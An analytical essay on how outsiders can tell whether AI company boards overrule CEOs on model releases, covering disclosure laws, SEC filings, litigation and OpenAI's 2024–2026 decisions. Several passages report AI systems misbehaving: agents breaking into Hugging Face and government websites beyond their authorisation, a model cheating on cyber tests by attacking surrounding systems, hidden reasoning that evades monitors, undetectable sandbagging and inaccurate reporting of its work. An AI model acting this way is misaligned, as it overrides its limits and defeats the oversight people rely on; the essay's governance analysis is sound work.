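Legislators have begun to require reports from companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose amended version closely resembles SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined.

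| Report | Trigger | Who receives it | Deadline | What it could show of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, transparency report | Release of a new frontier model | The public | Day of release | The effect |
| California, summary of risks from internal use | None, it is routine | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the company sets another schedule | The effect, at most |
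| California, incident report | A critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, with a 24-hour warning to an authority if lives are in imminent danger | Harm that followed |
| New York, incident report | A safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Harm that followed |
| EU Code, model report | Release in the EU | The European Commission's AI Office | Day of release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | Possibly an override to proceed |
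| EU Code, incident report | A serious incident | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Harm that followed |

None of these rules requires a company to report that its board reversed a CEO's decision. Incident reports are especially unlikely to reveal that a board overrode a CEO to stop a release, because if the board blocks a dangerous model in time, there is no incident to report. If a board ordered a release and people died, the company would have to tell California when the incident happened, what it was and why it qualified as reportable, but not who had approved the launch. The state exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year.

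The EU Code comes closest to requiring disclosure of an override. A company that signs it must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. If the board had ordered a launch against the CEO's judgement, an honest explanation would have to mention the board. However, the AI Office keeps the full report confidential, and the company has to publish a summary only where that helps to control the risk.

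For the Code's purposes, OpenAI assigns risk oversight to the directors of an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, and not to the SSC. OpenAI's account of a decision might therefore describe what the Irish directors reviewed, even if the important argument took place in California.

These laws do more to prevent false statements than to require complete ones. Under SB 53, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A company might break this rule if it said its CEO and experts had freely chosen a launch date that the board had imposed, but probably not if it only announced the date.

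SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. The law does not give them the same protection if they go to a newspaper. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law.

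A safety researcher would have a fair claim to this protection if she revealed that directors had ordered the release of a model her team considered dangerous, but not if she revealed that they had stopped a launch, because stopping it endangered nobody. The law therefore gives outsiders, usually a government office, a better chance of learning about overrides that force a release than about those that block one. That is probably the right priority for public safety, but it does little to help a board convince the public that it would stop a dangerous launch, since the best evidence would be a launch it had already stopped.

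### Directors who resign from listed companies

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must report certain events on Form 8-K, which anyone can read on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 5.02 covers departures of directors and senior executives. If a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it in a filing within four business days.

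If the director wrote to the company about the circumstances, the company must file her letter too. It must also show her its description of them, let her respond, and file any response within two business days of receiving it. A director who loses a vote on a launch can therefore put her objection on the public record within days by resigning in writing.

For most other departures, the company has to report only the fact and the date. If a director says she is leaving to spend more time on her own business, the company discloses no disagreement, and studies of sudden departures suggest that directors often leave without giving the real reason. The rule also works best when the override failed, because directors who succeed in stopping a launch have no reason to resign. The CEO they overruled might resign, but Item 5.02 does not require the company to explain why a CEO has left.

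The rule applies to Alphabet and Meta, and has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026. It does not apply to OpenAI, which has yet to list. A listing would only partly change this, because the company with public shareholders would presumably be OpenAI Group, where Kolter and Paul Christiano are only observers. If either resigned from the SSC in protest, Item 5.02 would not apply on its ordinary wording.

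Outsiders can learn a great deal from a company's other filings about who holds power, but very little about how they have used it. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported that Anthropic's prospectus had about 94 pages of risk factors. Anthropic also explained that if fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins after 90 days, and then the share loses its votes. But SEC rules do not require a company to list decisions that its board has reversed.

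Listed companies have no general duty to disclose everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. If Anthropic blamed a delay on a shortage of chips when its board had stopped the model on safety grounds, investors who lost money might have a case. They would have a much weaker case if the company only announced a later date.

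### Shareholders who ask for the minutes

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a shareholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed this right mainly to formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings, records of board and committee actions, and the papers directors received in connection with those actions. A court can order more only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has not kept minutes or the shareholder shows a compelling need.

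A shareholder can still request the records in which a formal override would appear. The minutes should show the vote, and the board papers should show what the experts advised. An informal override would probably not appear in those records. If two directors telephoned the CEO and persuaded him to wait a month, the only traces might be in messages that shareholders can no longer ordinarily obtain under section 220.

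The shareholder must also describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. To investigate wrongdoing, she needs some credible evidence that it may have occurred, and curiosity about a late launch is not enough. A board that stopped a model for safety reasons has usually done nothing wrong, so its minutes would be harder to obtain than those of a board that ordered a reckless release. Even a successful request does not make the records public, because the company can insist on confidentiality. The public generally learns what they contain if the shareholder later sues and quotes them in a complaint.

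It can take years for outsiders to learn what a board discussed. In the Boeing case, shareholders used section 220 to obtain internal records, then based their complaint on them. The first 737 MAX crash was in October 2018. In September 2021, the court published its long account of what directors had and had not discussed.

At Anthropic, anyone who buys a share can now ask to inspect company records, provided they have a proper purpose. OpenAI has fewer shareholders, and private companies often ask employees to waive inspection rights when they receive shares. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also belongs to the Foundation, a non-profit without shareholders. An investor in OpenAI Group could ask for that company's minutes, but probably couldn't get the SSC's unless OpenAI Group has copies.

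Public benefit corporations must also send shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how they have promoted their public benefit. A company could describe a halted launch there as proof of its commitment, but it chooses what to include. Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement, though its charter or bylaws may.

### Leaks

Leaks are the fastest source of information, as the press reports about GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Many employees know when a launch slips, and some talk to journalists, but far fewer know why it slipped. If the SSC has five members, only those five, a few executives and perhaps some lawyers could leak an account of its vote, and each would fear that the others could identify them. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said their former colleagues were already afraid to speak openly.

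A leak can also leave outsiders unsure what happened. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It should be easier to establish whether a team exists than what a few directors decided on a call. If a newspaper reported that the SSC had blocked a launch, and OpenAI replied that the committee had only asked questions, outsiders would have little basis for choosing between the accounts.

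### Court evidence and official investigations

Witnesses in court have to answer questions that they could decline in an interview. Kolter refused to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release. Six months later, he testified in *Musk v. OpenAI* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Elon Musk had sued over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the committee's record mattered only as evidence of how much control the non-profit still had.

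Kolter's evidence is the best outsiders have about how the SSC has used its power, and they have it only because one of the richest people in the world paid for years of litigation. But the published accounts omit which models were involved, when the requests were made and what the Safety Advisory Group had advised, so outsiders still cannot tell whether either delay was an override.

In the same lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever testified about the November 2023 dismissal of Altman. The public learned of the dismissal within minutes, but Helen Toner gave her account six months later, and Sutskever testified after nearly two years. A launch that directors quietly delayed would attract far less interest from journalists and litigants, so what happened might never become public.

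Litigants can also subpoena a company's critics. O'Brien reported that OpenAI, while preparing its defence against Musk, had a subpoena served on Nathan Calvin at his home. Outsiders who collect information about the company may be more careful about what they write down as a result.

Attorneys general can demand documents before any lawsuit begins. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

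Those are allegations, and the two numbers may be based on different definitions of an incident. If the numbers are roughly right, the investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had. But the California Attorney General says OpenAI refused to give details of all the known incidents, and responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An OpenAI spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office.

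A board's decision would be harder for investigators to find than these incidents, because a vote to delay a model has no outside victim who might notice and complain, as Hugging Face did when agents broke into its systems. However, Bonta has sued the Foundation as well as OpenAI Group, so his lawyers can ask for the SSC's records if the case proceeds. The court may let OpenAI keep much of that material confidential, and the rest could take a year or more to become public.

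### What an override report could contain

A company could avoid relying on these accidents by reporting each override itself. The report need not be long. If a committee had stopped the model in the earlier example about time-limited cyberattack tests, its report might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | The CEO decided on March 9, and the committee voted on March 12 |
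| CEO's decision | Release the model to all business customers on March 16 |
| Experts' advice | Safeguards sufficient, release recommended |
| What the board changed | No release until an outside laboratory has repeated the cyberattack tests without the time limit |
| Reasons | Some tests ended while the model was still making progress, so the results may understate its ability |
| Vote | Four to one |
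| Details withheld | The attack methods, which the committee will publish 90 days after engineers fix the weaknesses |

The line on the experts' advice matters most to outsiders. Without it, they could not tell whether the board had backed its experts against the CEO or gone against both. The entry on what changed also has to be specific, because "additional safety work" could mean a month of testing or one more meeting.

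The deadline for reporting an override should depend on whether the board stopped a launch or ordered one. If directors stop a launch, the public is no worse off for hearing about it a few weeks later. OpenAI already accepts a 30-day deadline for explaining changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the same deadline would be easy to defend here. If directors order a launch that the CEO and the experts opposed, people may face the risk from the first day, so the company should report the override no later than the launch, even if it postpones the technical details.

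SB 53 offers a model for redactions. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as its security concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A committee could similarly say whether the redacted details were central to its decision.

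The committee should write the report, since managers whose decision it has reversed have an interest in the wording. The CEO could attach a reply, as a departing director can under Item 5.02. The committee should also publish the number of overrides each year, even if it is zero. Otherwise outsiders could not tell whether there had been no overrides or the committee had chosen not to disclose them.

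### Bodies that already publish reversals

Meta pays for an Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews some of the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its ruling on a post binds Meta unless compliance would break the law. The Oversight Board publishes each decision in full, including the facts, Meta's reasons, its own reasons and any minority view, without naming the members who disagreed. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly to any wider recommendations.

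The Oversight Board also publishes short summaries of cases in which Meta reversed a decision about a post after the Board brought the post to Meta's attention. It doesn't have to overrule Meta in these cases, but the public still learns that the Oversight Board prompted the change. An AI company's committee could publish similar summaries when the CEO withdraws a launch after directors ask about it.

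Meta's Oversight Board is only a partial comparison. A user whose post Meta removes knows about the decision and can appeal it, while few people outside an AI company know that a launch decision exists. A disputed post is also usually safe to describe in public, and the Oversight Board has no power over Meta's products or AI models. Its record shows that a technology company can survive having its reversals published regularly, but these reversals do Meta little harm.

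Central banks publish disagreements about decisions with much larger consequences. The Bank of England publishes the minutes and each member's vote, by name, with every interest-rate decision. The US Federal Reserve names dissenters in its statement on the day of the decision, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. An AI company could similarly publish the outcome first and the sensitive details much later.

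The Bank of England's experience also suggests that a leader can be publicly overruled without having to resign. Mervyn King, its governor from 2003 to 2013, was on the losing side of several votes, including five-to-four votes in August 2005 and June 2007. He remained governor, and the markets did not treat either vote as a crisis. But the Bank's committee votes on a fixed schedule, and people expect its members to differ. A single override report after years of silence would look much more dramatic, which is another reason to publish the number of overrides every year.

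### Objections to publishing

Companies would object first on security grounds, because a report that directors had blocked a model would alert thieves and foreign intelligence services that the company had something valuable and dangerous on its servers. Yet OpenAI itself announced that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity and that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. After disclosures like these, an attacker would learn little more from hearing that a committee had imposed a delay. A description of the weakness could help an attacker, but the company can withhold it until engineers have fixed the problem.

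A company's lawyers would worry that a report of an override could be used as evidence against the board. If the board ordered a launch and people died, the victims' lawyers would quote the report in their complaint. But they would probably obtain the board's minutes during the lawsuit anyway, so the report would mainly give them the evidence sooner. It could even help directors who had studied the risk carefully, because it would record their reasons before anyone knew the outcome.

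A report that the board had overridden the CEO to stop a release would show that the CEO and the experts had been ready to release something that directors considered unsafe. People harmed by an earlier model might cite the report as proof of careless management. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem in US courts by generally barring plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been negligent. Legislators could give override reports comparable protection, so that companies would not increase their legal risk by disclosing that their boards had been cautious.

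Publicity might also make directors less candid with each other. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, whose policymakers learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the language of the same transcripts and also found signs of conformity. But they found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly, and they judged that the change had made discussion more informative on balance.

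Both studies are about publishing what people said in meetings. An override report would give the outcome and the board's collective reasons, so a director could still ask a naive question or change her mind in private. Publishing the vote is riskier because a four-to-one result invites speculation about who dissented. A committee that found this inhibiting could leave out the vote and publish the rest.

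The hardest problem is that a CEO and directors who dislike publicity can avoid a formal override. The CEO can ask the committee informally, learn that it would object and announce a delay as his own idea. Researchers suspect that Chinese boards settle many disagreements this way because they must publish dissent. The public would be just as safe from the model, and the CEO would keep his standing, but the report would not mention the disagreement. Over time, the committee might vote so rarely that it would be out of practice when a CEO refused to give way.

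A company could reduce this by asking the CEO to submit a launch decision in writing before the committee discusses it. The committee would then report any change that followed its intervention, whether or not it had voted. The rule would miss conversations held before the CEO wrote anything down. It would also produce some trivial reports, since directors' questions may delay a launch by a few days without anyone disagreeing. It would therefore need a threshold, such as a delay of more than a week or any change to a safeguard.

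Kolter's testimony suggests how much the number of reported overrides would depend on the definition of "override". If neither of the two delays reversed a decision Altman had already made, a report limited to strict overrides would have counted none. A report that counted every change following the committee's intervention would have included at least two, and perhaps also the models held up by the committee's questions.

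## What would count as proof that a board used its power

Outsiders can't tell whether Kolter's two delays were overrides, because nobody has published what Sam Altman had decided before the committee asked for them. Most public evidence about boards and AI models has the same gap. Outsiders can often see that a launch slipped or that directors looked at a model, but not who decided what, or in which order.

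### A record that would settle it

An outsider could be confident that the board overruled the CEO if she had a dated record of his decision, a later and different decision by the board, and confirmation of both from someone independent of the company. The order of the dates matters most. If the CEO approves a launch on Monday and a board committee blocks it on Thursday, the committee has overruled him. But if he announces a delay after directors raise concerns, they may have persuaded him, or he may have been about to delay anyway.

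To show that directors contradicted the experts as well as the CEO, the record must include the advisory group's final recommendation and its date, because experts can change their advice. Suppose the group clears a model and the CEO approves it, but a bad test result then leads the group to withdraw its clearance. If the board blocks the launch the next day, it has overruled the CEO but agreed with the experts, which is easier than overruling both.

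Independent confirmation matters because a company may want to look well governed. A CEO could approve a launch that he expects the committee to block, so that the company can cite the block when legislators ask about its safeguards. The minutes would look the same as those of a real dispute, but an investigator could tell the two apart by checking how far the company had prepared for the launch. The directors changed a real plan if the company had promised customers a date and reserved the computing capacity, but the CEO gave up nothing if the engineers were still weeks from finishing. The investigator would therefore need launch plans and internal messages as well as minutes, and an attorney general or a court is more likely to get those than a journalist.

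There might be better records when a board forces a release than when it blocks one. A CEO forced to release a model he considers dangerous will want proof that he objected, in case the model causes harm. He has much less reason to document that directors stopped him from releasing a model they thought unsafe.

### Weaker signs and their ordinary explanations

Nobody outside an AI company has a record like that, and the weaker signs outsiders do have could each appear without an override. The table lists the most informative signs first.

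| Sign | What it supports | Explanation without an override |
|---|---|---|
| A director's later testimony | Directors asked for a change | The CEO had not yet decided, or already agreed |
| A condition added after board review | The launch plan changed | The experts recommended the condition, or the CEO had planned it all along |
| An unexplained delay | Something held up the launch | Software faults, a shortage of computing capacity or a government review |
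| A statement that the board "reviewed" the model | Directors received some information | They read a summary and left the decision alone |

Testimony ranks highest because a director under oath risks prosecution for lying and has to answer follow-up questions. But a year later, a witness may remember that the committee asked for a delay and not remember whether the CEO had already approved the launch. Witnesses can also have a stake in the answer. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, evidence that the non-profit's committee was active tended to help OpenAI, and Kolter, who testified, chairs that committee. Documents supporting his testimony would make it stronger evidence, though his position is no reason to think it was false.

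A launch condition that appears after a board review is evidence of an override only if it was missing from the version of the plan the CEO approved. Advisory groups often recommend conditions, even restrictive ones, and the CEO may have included one before the directors saw the plan. An outsider would need both versions to tell, and companies publish only the last.

A single delayed launch is very weak evidence that a board used its power, because launches are delayed for many reasons. Suppose that a quarter of launches slip for ordinary reasons and that the board, independently of those reasons, blocks one launch in 20. Then 28.75% of launches would be late, and the board would have played a part in only about one in six of those (5 out of 28.75).

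Government review is one ordinary reason a launch might be delayed, and it applied to OpenAI's Astra. Altman confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed the model before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The review was voluntary. The process can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, which could in principle delay a launch by a month on its own. Because the White House has not published the rules, outsiders can't tell how long Astra's review took or whether OpenAI waited for it.

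A company can truthfully say that its board "reviewed" a model whether the directors spent two days questioning the testers or received a one-page summary an hour before launch. It could say this about every model, so the statement does not help distinguish an active board from a passive one. It does at least show that the model was brought to the directors, which OpenAI's board could not count on in 2022.

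Several weak signs can add up to stronger evidence if they come from different sources. A late launch, a new restriction and a director's remark that the committee had been busy would together be worth investigating. If all three came from the same press release, they would be little better than a single sign.

### Why silence proves little

If outsiders have never heard of an override at a company, that is only weak evidence that its board is passive. Suppose, for illustration, that a company makes 20 releases. A passive board never overrules the CEO, while an active board overrules him on 5% of releases, and each override has a 20% chance of becoming public.

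With the active board, each release has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance of producing a public override, so the chance of seeing none in 20 releases is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. With the passive board, that chance is 1. Seeing no public overrides is therefore nearly as likely with a board that intervenes as with one that never does.

An outsider who first put the chance that the board was active at 50% should lower her estimate only to 0.82 ÷ 1.82, or 45%, after 20 releases with no word of an override. If the company had to disclose every override, the chance of such silence with an active board would fall from 0.82 to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and her estimate would fall to 26%. Without that duty, it would take about 102 releases of silence to lower her estimate that far.

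The 5% rate is high for a board. Israeli boards refused only 1% of business proposals. If a board overruled its CEO at that rate, there would be an 82% chance of no override in 20 releases, even if the company disclosed everything.

A confirmed override is much more informative than a lack of reported overrides. A passive board never overrules the CEO, so one confirmed case would show that the board is not passive, even after many releases with no reported override. But if the experts had not sided with the CEO in that case, it would not show whether the board would overrule a CEO who follows expert safety advice.

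### Vetoes that the CEO anticipates

The calculation leaves out the CEO's behaviour. A CEO who expects the committee to refuse a launch will usually change the plan before submitting it, because he loses less standing that way than by losing a vote. The directors have then affected the decision, but there is no override to disclose.

Suppose the active board would object to 5% of the CEO's original release plans, but he foresees four out of five of those objections and changes the plans first. The board then overrules him on only 1% of releases.

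| Board | Chance of no public override in 20 releases | Estimate that the board is active, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Active, 20% of overrides become public | 0.82 | 45% |
| Active, all overrides become public | 0.36 | 26% |
| Active, CEO foresees four objections in five, all overrides become public | 0.82 | 45% |
| Active, CEO foresees four objections in five, 20% become public | 0.96 | 49% |

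So even a strict disclosure rule would reveal little if the CEO were good at predicting his directors' objections. A rule that covered plans changed after directors asked about them would reveal some of these cases, but not those where he changed the plan before anyone asked.

President George W. Bush vetoed no bill until July 2006, five and a half years into his presidency, but few people thought this meant he would never veto one. His party controlled Congress for most of that time, and his officials announced in advance which provisions he would reject, giving Congress a chance to remove them. Because the White House publishes many of its veto threats, outsiders can compare a bill before and after one. They can't make the same comparison at an AI company, because its committee makes no public threats and the public never sees the CEO's first plan.

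Christiano could change OpenAI's decisions without ever voting against one, because he has published views that make his objections easier to predict. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these numbers were subjective. Altman now knows roughly how much danger this member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sees, so he might order more tests before bringing a model to the committee.

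A passive board could also use this argument as an excuse, since directors who have never opposed anything can always say that the CEO avoided proposals they would have rejected. To test the claim, an investigator could look for early launch plans that mention the committee, such as a note that directors won't accept a model without a longer cyberattack test. She could also check whether plans became more cautious after the committee's membership changed. At OpenAI that comparison would be hard to interpret, because Christiano joined within two months of the Hugging Face attack, which itself gave management reasons for caution.

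No CEO can predict every vote, especially when a new model raises a danger the directors have never discussed. An active board should therefore overrule its CEO occasionally, even if the CEO tries hard to avoid it. Twenty releases without an override are too few to draw a conclusion from, but a hundred under a strict disclosure rule would be a reason to doubt that the board is active.

### Who decided at OpenAI, from 2024 to 2026

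OpenAI has published more about its release decisions than most companies, and several of them look at first like possible overrides to stop.

| Decision | Whom OpenAI named | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review of o1, September 2024 | The SSC and the board, as reviewers | Statement of a review |
| Two-week training pause, summer 2026 | "We" | Pause, with a reason |
| Delay of Astra, August 2026 | "We" | Delay, with a reason |
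| Release of Astra, September 3, 2026 | The Safety Advisory Group recommended, "OpenAI leadership" decided | Release, with conditions |
| Second training pause, September 2026 | "We" | Pause, with a reason |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 28, 2026 | OpenAI, through its head of safety systems | Delay, with a reason |

#### The review of o1

o1 was a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. In its post of September 16, 2024, OpenAI said that the SSC had reviewed the criteria the company used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch, as well as the results of its safety tests. The full board had reviewed the safety assessment too. OpenAI reported no objection, vote or change to the launch. It had released a first version, o1-preview, four days earlier, and it gave no date for the review, so the directors may have seen the assessment before the launch or after it.

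The SSC was also barely independent at the time, since Altman was a member until the September announcement. If the committee reviewed o1 before then, he may have helped review a launch he had approved as CEO, and the committee could not have overruled him because it was still only advisory. The review of o1 is evidence only that safety results reached the directors.

#### The summer pause and Astra's delay

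In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It continued smaller work under stricter controls, but delayed some larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set tougher safety requirements. It restarted a large run on August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still paused on September 1.

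All of this comes from the September 1 post on Astra, in which OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. The company wrote "we" throughout and did not name the board, the SSC or even the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

A corporate "we" can include the directors, so OpenAI's failure to name the SSC is only slight evidence that the committee played no part in stopping a training run. OpenAI named the SSC in 2024 when it announced the committee's new independence, so one might expect it to do so again if the committee had stopped a run. But it might also leave the SSC out to avoid suggesting that the directors and the CEO had disagreed.

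The pause can also be explained without an override. The company's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and any competent CEO would want to know why before continuing. OpenAI said it restarted the run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, and there is no sign that the board pushed a reluctant management to do it.

#### Astra's release

OpenAI was more specific about who approved Astra's release. It explained in the safeguards section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an internal Safeguards Report had informed the SAG's recommendation and also "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This matches the division of roles in the Preparedness Framework.

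OpenAI did not mention the SSC in that passage, although the committee is supposed to have the right to approve the company's actions on safety. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. Both accounts can be right if leadership judges the safeguards first and the committee then has to agree. In that case the committee approved Astra before September 3, and the approval date would help show how much time the directors had to consider the evidence.

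The experts and the CEO appear to have agreed on Astra, so a board that stopped it would have had to overrule both. The evidence OpenAI published would have given an attentive director something to ask about. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute estimated that Astra could solve maths problems worth about 31 minutes of work without writing out any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can't see this work. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra when it acts as an agent.

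OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on tests deliberately and hide this, which researchers call sandbagging. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried this covertly.

A director could have asked for another month so that the institute could finish its tests, but she could also have found good reasons to agree with the release. OpenAI gave models very hard cyberattack tasks and left them a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. A board might have approved the launch whether or not it had read these results, so approval alone doesn't show that it was careful.

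OpenAI first released Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. If the SSC had added that restriction against Altman's wishes, it would have been an override. But the framework lets the SAG recommend narrower release conditions, and OpenAI presented the restriction as part of its own plan, so it could have come about without the directors intervening.

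The system card counts against an override to proceed. In it, OpenAI said that its leadership had found the safeguards sufficient. If the board had forced Astra's launch on an unwilling CEO, that statement would have been true only if Altman, or whoever decided on his behalf, had later agreed with the board.

#### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models and, as Beaumont reported, said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." Again it was unclear who "we" referred to. If the SSC also had to be confident before training could resume, it had a veto over the restart, but if management could decide alone, the directors might have learned of the restart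 afterwards.

Days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the most plausible candidate for a board overriding a CEO to stop a release, because the company had intended to release the model and then did not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave technical reasons in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users, although it gave up less easily than earlier models.

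Helen Toner, who helped to dismiss Altman in 2023, discussed the decision the next morning in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She called it a good decision and attributed it to OpenAI, which she said had thought the model was ready and was now less sure. If she was right, someone at OpenAI changed their mind, but outsiders would see the same change after a board override or a disappointing test. Toner had been off the board for almost three years and was interpreting a public announcement, so her summary is not inside evidence for either explanation.

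Altman also had his own reasons to wait, so directors would hardly have needed to force him. He had already joined other executives in publicly calling for slower development, and OpenAI announced the delay a day before he and his counterparts were due to meet President Trump. It would have been awkward for him to launch a model that his own safety staff considered inadequate so soon after that call.

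OpenAI was no clearer in November about who had made these decisions. It said that the SAG may help review safety decisions inside the company and that the SSC oversees them for the board, but it again used "we" when describing the training pause and the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. A description of the SSC's permanent role can't show what the committee did in either case.

### Anthropic's pause and Meta's delay

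Anthropic announced on August 31, 2026, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Neither announcement is enough to establish who made the decision.

An override is not the most likely explanation for either case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has said that the industry needs to slow down, so a pause fits his stated views. At Meta, the directors would have had to block a model against the wishes of Zuckerberg, who can replace them, and he would have little reason to cite the result as an example of the company's caution. The directors may have persuaded him in private, but he would then have made the decision himself.

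### Whether anyone has confirmed an override

No confirmed override at OpenAI had become public by late November 2026, in either direction. The closest evidence of an override to stop a model is still Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay, which is stronger than anything OpenAI has published about o1, Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra. The board used its power far more drastically when it dismissed Altman as CEO in November 2023, but that did not reverse a decision about a model.

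There is even less evidence that a board has overruled management to go ahead with a launch. None of OpenAI's decisions since 2024 looks like a launch that management opposed. OpenAI has identified the decision-makers for only one release, Astra's, and the company's leadership supported it.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the SSC is passive. OpenAI has no duty to announce overrides, and the committee has been independent only since September 2024, so the situation for outsiders is close to the example with 20 releases and 20% disclosure. Someone who thought in 2024 that the committee was probably active, or that it was probably passive, has had little reason to change her mind since.

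Christiano wrote when he joined the SSC that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Outsiders can verify that OpenAI delayed Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but not yet that a director had any part in either decision. Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the risks. He was giving his impression as a new director who had not yet taken part in a release decision with them.
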